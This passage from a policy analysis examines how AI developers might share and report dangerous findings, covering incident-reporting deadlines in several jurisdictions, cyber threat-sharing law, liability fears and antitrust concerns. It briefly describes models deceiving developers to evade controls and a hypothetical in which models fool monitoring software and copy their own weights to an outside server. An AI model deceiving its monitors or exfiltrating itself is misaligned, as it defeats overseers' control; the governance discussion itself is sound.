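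| Confidentiality | Exempt from the state's public records law, but the office may pass reports to other parts of government | State law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and records that could endanger people | Authorities must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

California's definition covers four situations. Three involve actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after a developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. In the fourth, a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

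Most dangerous findings would not meet any of these definitions. Like the SAFE draft, the laws mainly cover events, not unused jailbreaks or worrying test results. Developers can usually keep such findings within a joint review without missing a reporting deadline.

Unsafe behaviour is harder to classify. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reports that the EU is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that broke into outside organisations in 2026, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act covers a model that escapes a test. The breaches caused no publicly known deaths or injuries, so they probably fell outside most of California's definition.

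### One finding, six reports

Suppose developers A and B use the same monitoring software. On Monday 1 March 2027, each discovers that its newest model has deceived the software and copied some of its own weights to an outside server. Assume the events meet all three legal definitions. The developers realise they have the same problem and agree to a 45-day embargo.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
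| 4 March | Both developers' reports to New York are due |
| 6 March | Both reports to the EU are due, under the code's five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| 16 March | Both reports to California are due |
| 1 April | A releases a new model and has to publish a summary of its catastrophic risks under SB 53 |
| 15 April | The embargo ends |

In the first 15 days, two developers file six initial reports about one fault with three authorities. Each developer describes the fault in its own words, and may file in New York before realising that the other has the same problem. An official who reads both reports might think that two models had independently learned the same behaviour, when the common cause was the monitoring software.

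The developers can't avoid these duties by promising each other secrecy. Their embargo therefore needs an exception for reports the law requires, and anyone who files one should tell the coordinator which authorities now have the information. Each developer would still report separately on its own model, but the coordinator could give both a reference number and a short description of the shared fault to include. This proposal would let the authorities recognise duplicate reports without a change in the law.

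Releasing the new model on 1 April is more awkward because A's risk summary is public. SB 53 allows A to redact details for security reasons but forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A could say that it is dealing with a serious monitoring fault without explaining how the fault works, but it could not claim that its monitoring had performed well. If even that short statement would expose B, A should warn B beforehand or decide independently to delay the release.

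Congress could reduce the duplication. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes the proposed FRONTIER Act, which would require developers to report safety incidents under federal law. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the bill, says it would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. One federal report could then replace two of the reports in the example, but the EU would still need a separate one.

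### Protection for sharing cyber threats

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields companies from some lawsuits, including antitrust claims, when they share "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with each other or the federal government. Federal agencies also generally can't use what a company shares to regulate its lawful activities. The sharing must be for a cybersecurity purpose, and companies must remove personal information that is irrelevant to the threat.

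The Act does not mention jailbreaks, so whether it covers them depends on its definitions. An indicator can describe a security vulnerability or a way to defeat a security control, and the Act defines a security control as something that protects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. The examples below are an interpretation that no court has tested.

- A jailbreak that makes an AI agent reveal a customer's files probably qualifies, because it threatens confidential data.
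- A jailbreak that makes a chatbot explain how to produce a toxin probably does not, since the computer system itself is unharmed.
- A test result showing that a model is good at cyberattacks probably does not qualify either, unless it identifies a particular vulnerability or attack.

Developers could therefore have clear legal protection when they share one jailbreak but little protection when they share another that works in nearly the same way. If a batch contained both, each would need separate legal treatment.

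The protection may also be temporary. The Act was due to expire in September 2025, but Congress has extended it to 11 December 2026. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports that the House's version of the defence bill would extend it through 2035 and add a definition of AI. Adding that definition would not by itself make a biological jailbreak a cyber threat indicator. In November, 35 business associations asked Congress to keep the extension in the final bill.

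### Why fear of liability discourages written records

A joint review needs written reasons, scores and dissents. Legal scholars have warned that records of this kind could help someone prove negligence. For example, if a developer rates a jailbreak as severe in May and an attacker uses it in July, a victim's lawyer can quote the rating.

The number of people who might demand such documents grew in late 2026. The FTC has opened an investigation of several AI companies and is likely to compel them to hand over documents and their executives to testify, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). A White House task force is considering how to use existing liability laws against AI companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that members of the incoming Democratic majority have also promised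 investigations.

A cautious company might respond by discussing findings only by telephone, or by having its lawyers run the review so that it can claim legal privilege, which keeps some communications with lawyers out of court. Sharing a privileged document with a competitor can end that protection, unless the two companies have a sufficiently common legal interest. A company that takes these precautions will tend to keep its best analysis to itself. The other holders then receive a jailbreak without the reasons for its score, and nobody can check the decision later.

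Fear of lawsuits could plausibly explain poor records, but no public evidence shows how often it changes what AI developers write down. Keeping no record is also legally risky, because the developer can't easily prove that it acted promptly and may have broken a reporting law.

Lawmakers could protect voluntary reports without giving developers immunity. For example, a court might refuse to treat a report as an admission of fault but still let victims use the underlying test results and logs. A company would then gain nothing by leaving a finding out of the joint record, and an injured person could still prove what had happened.

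### Would cooperation entrench the largest companies?

Aidan Gomez of Cohere wrote that the rules for AI should not come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". According to Infocom's summary, he is concerned that the leading developers could use demands for stricter safety to protect their lead and set standards for everyone else. Ferguson shares this suspicion, and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

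Gomez runs a competitor of the companies he criticises, but one of the experts in the Chamber's article also points to a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Members of a joint arrangement might agree to hide failures that embarrass all of them, or write rules that smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Supporters can offer several safeguards, but these work better against some of these dangers than others.

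Open membership would let a company like Cohere receive warnings and vote on the rules, but joining can be expensive. If participation takes three full-time staff, that is 0.1% of the workforce at a company with 3,000 employees and 6% at one with 50. A scheme could reduce the burden by sending warnings to every affected developer, whether or not it has joined.

Outside members, such as academics or consumer groups, could object when companies protect themselves. To do so, they need the right to see the full findings and to publish a dissent that leaves out dangerous details. If the companies choose and pay them and can outvote them in private, they will mostly make the review look respectable.

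Published statistics would make it harder to hide failures, especially if they included the number of findings still secret after a year. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual anonymised summary of the incident reports it receives, which could serve as a partial check. Neither set of figures would include a finding that every holder had decided not to record, so an auditor would also have to compare the totals with a sample of the companies' own test logs.

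The best protection against a joint cover-up is a limit on how long developers can keep a finding secret. If the developers holding the finding published in stages, as proposed earlier, the fixed date for the first announcement would set that limit, provided that only someone independent of them could approve a delay. This would not help a small developer struggling with the cost of the rules.

That developer's main protection is a limit on the joint body's powers. If the body only matches findings, scores them and sends warnings, it can do little to keep a rival's product off the market. If a bad score could block a release, the body's founders would have much more influence, so a public authority should decide whether to block a release, and developers should be able to appeal.
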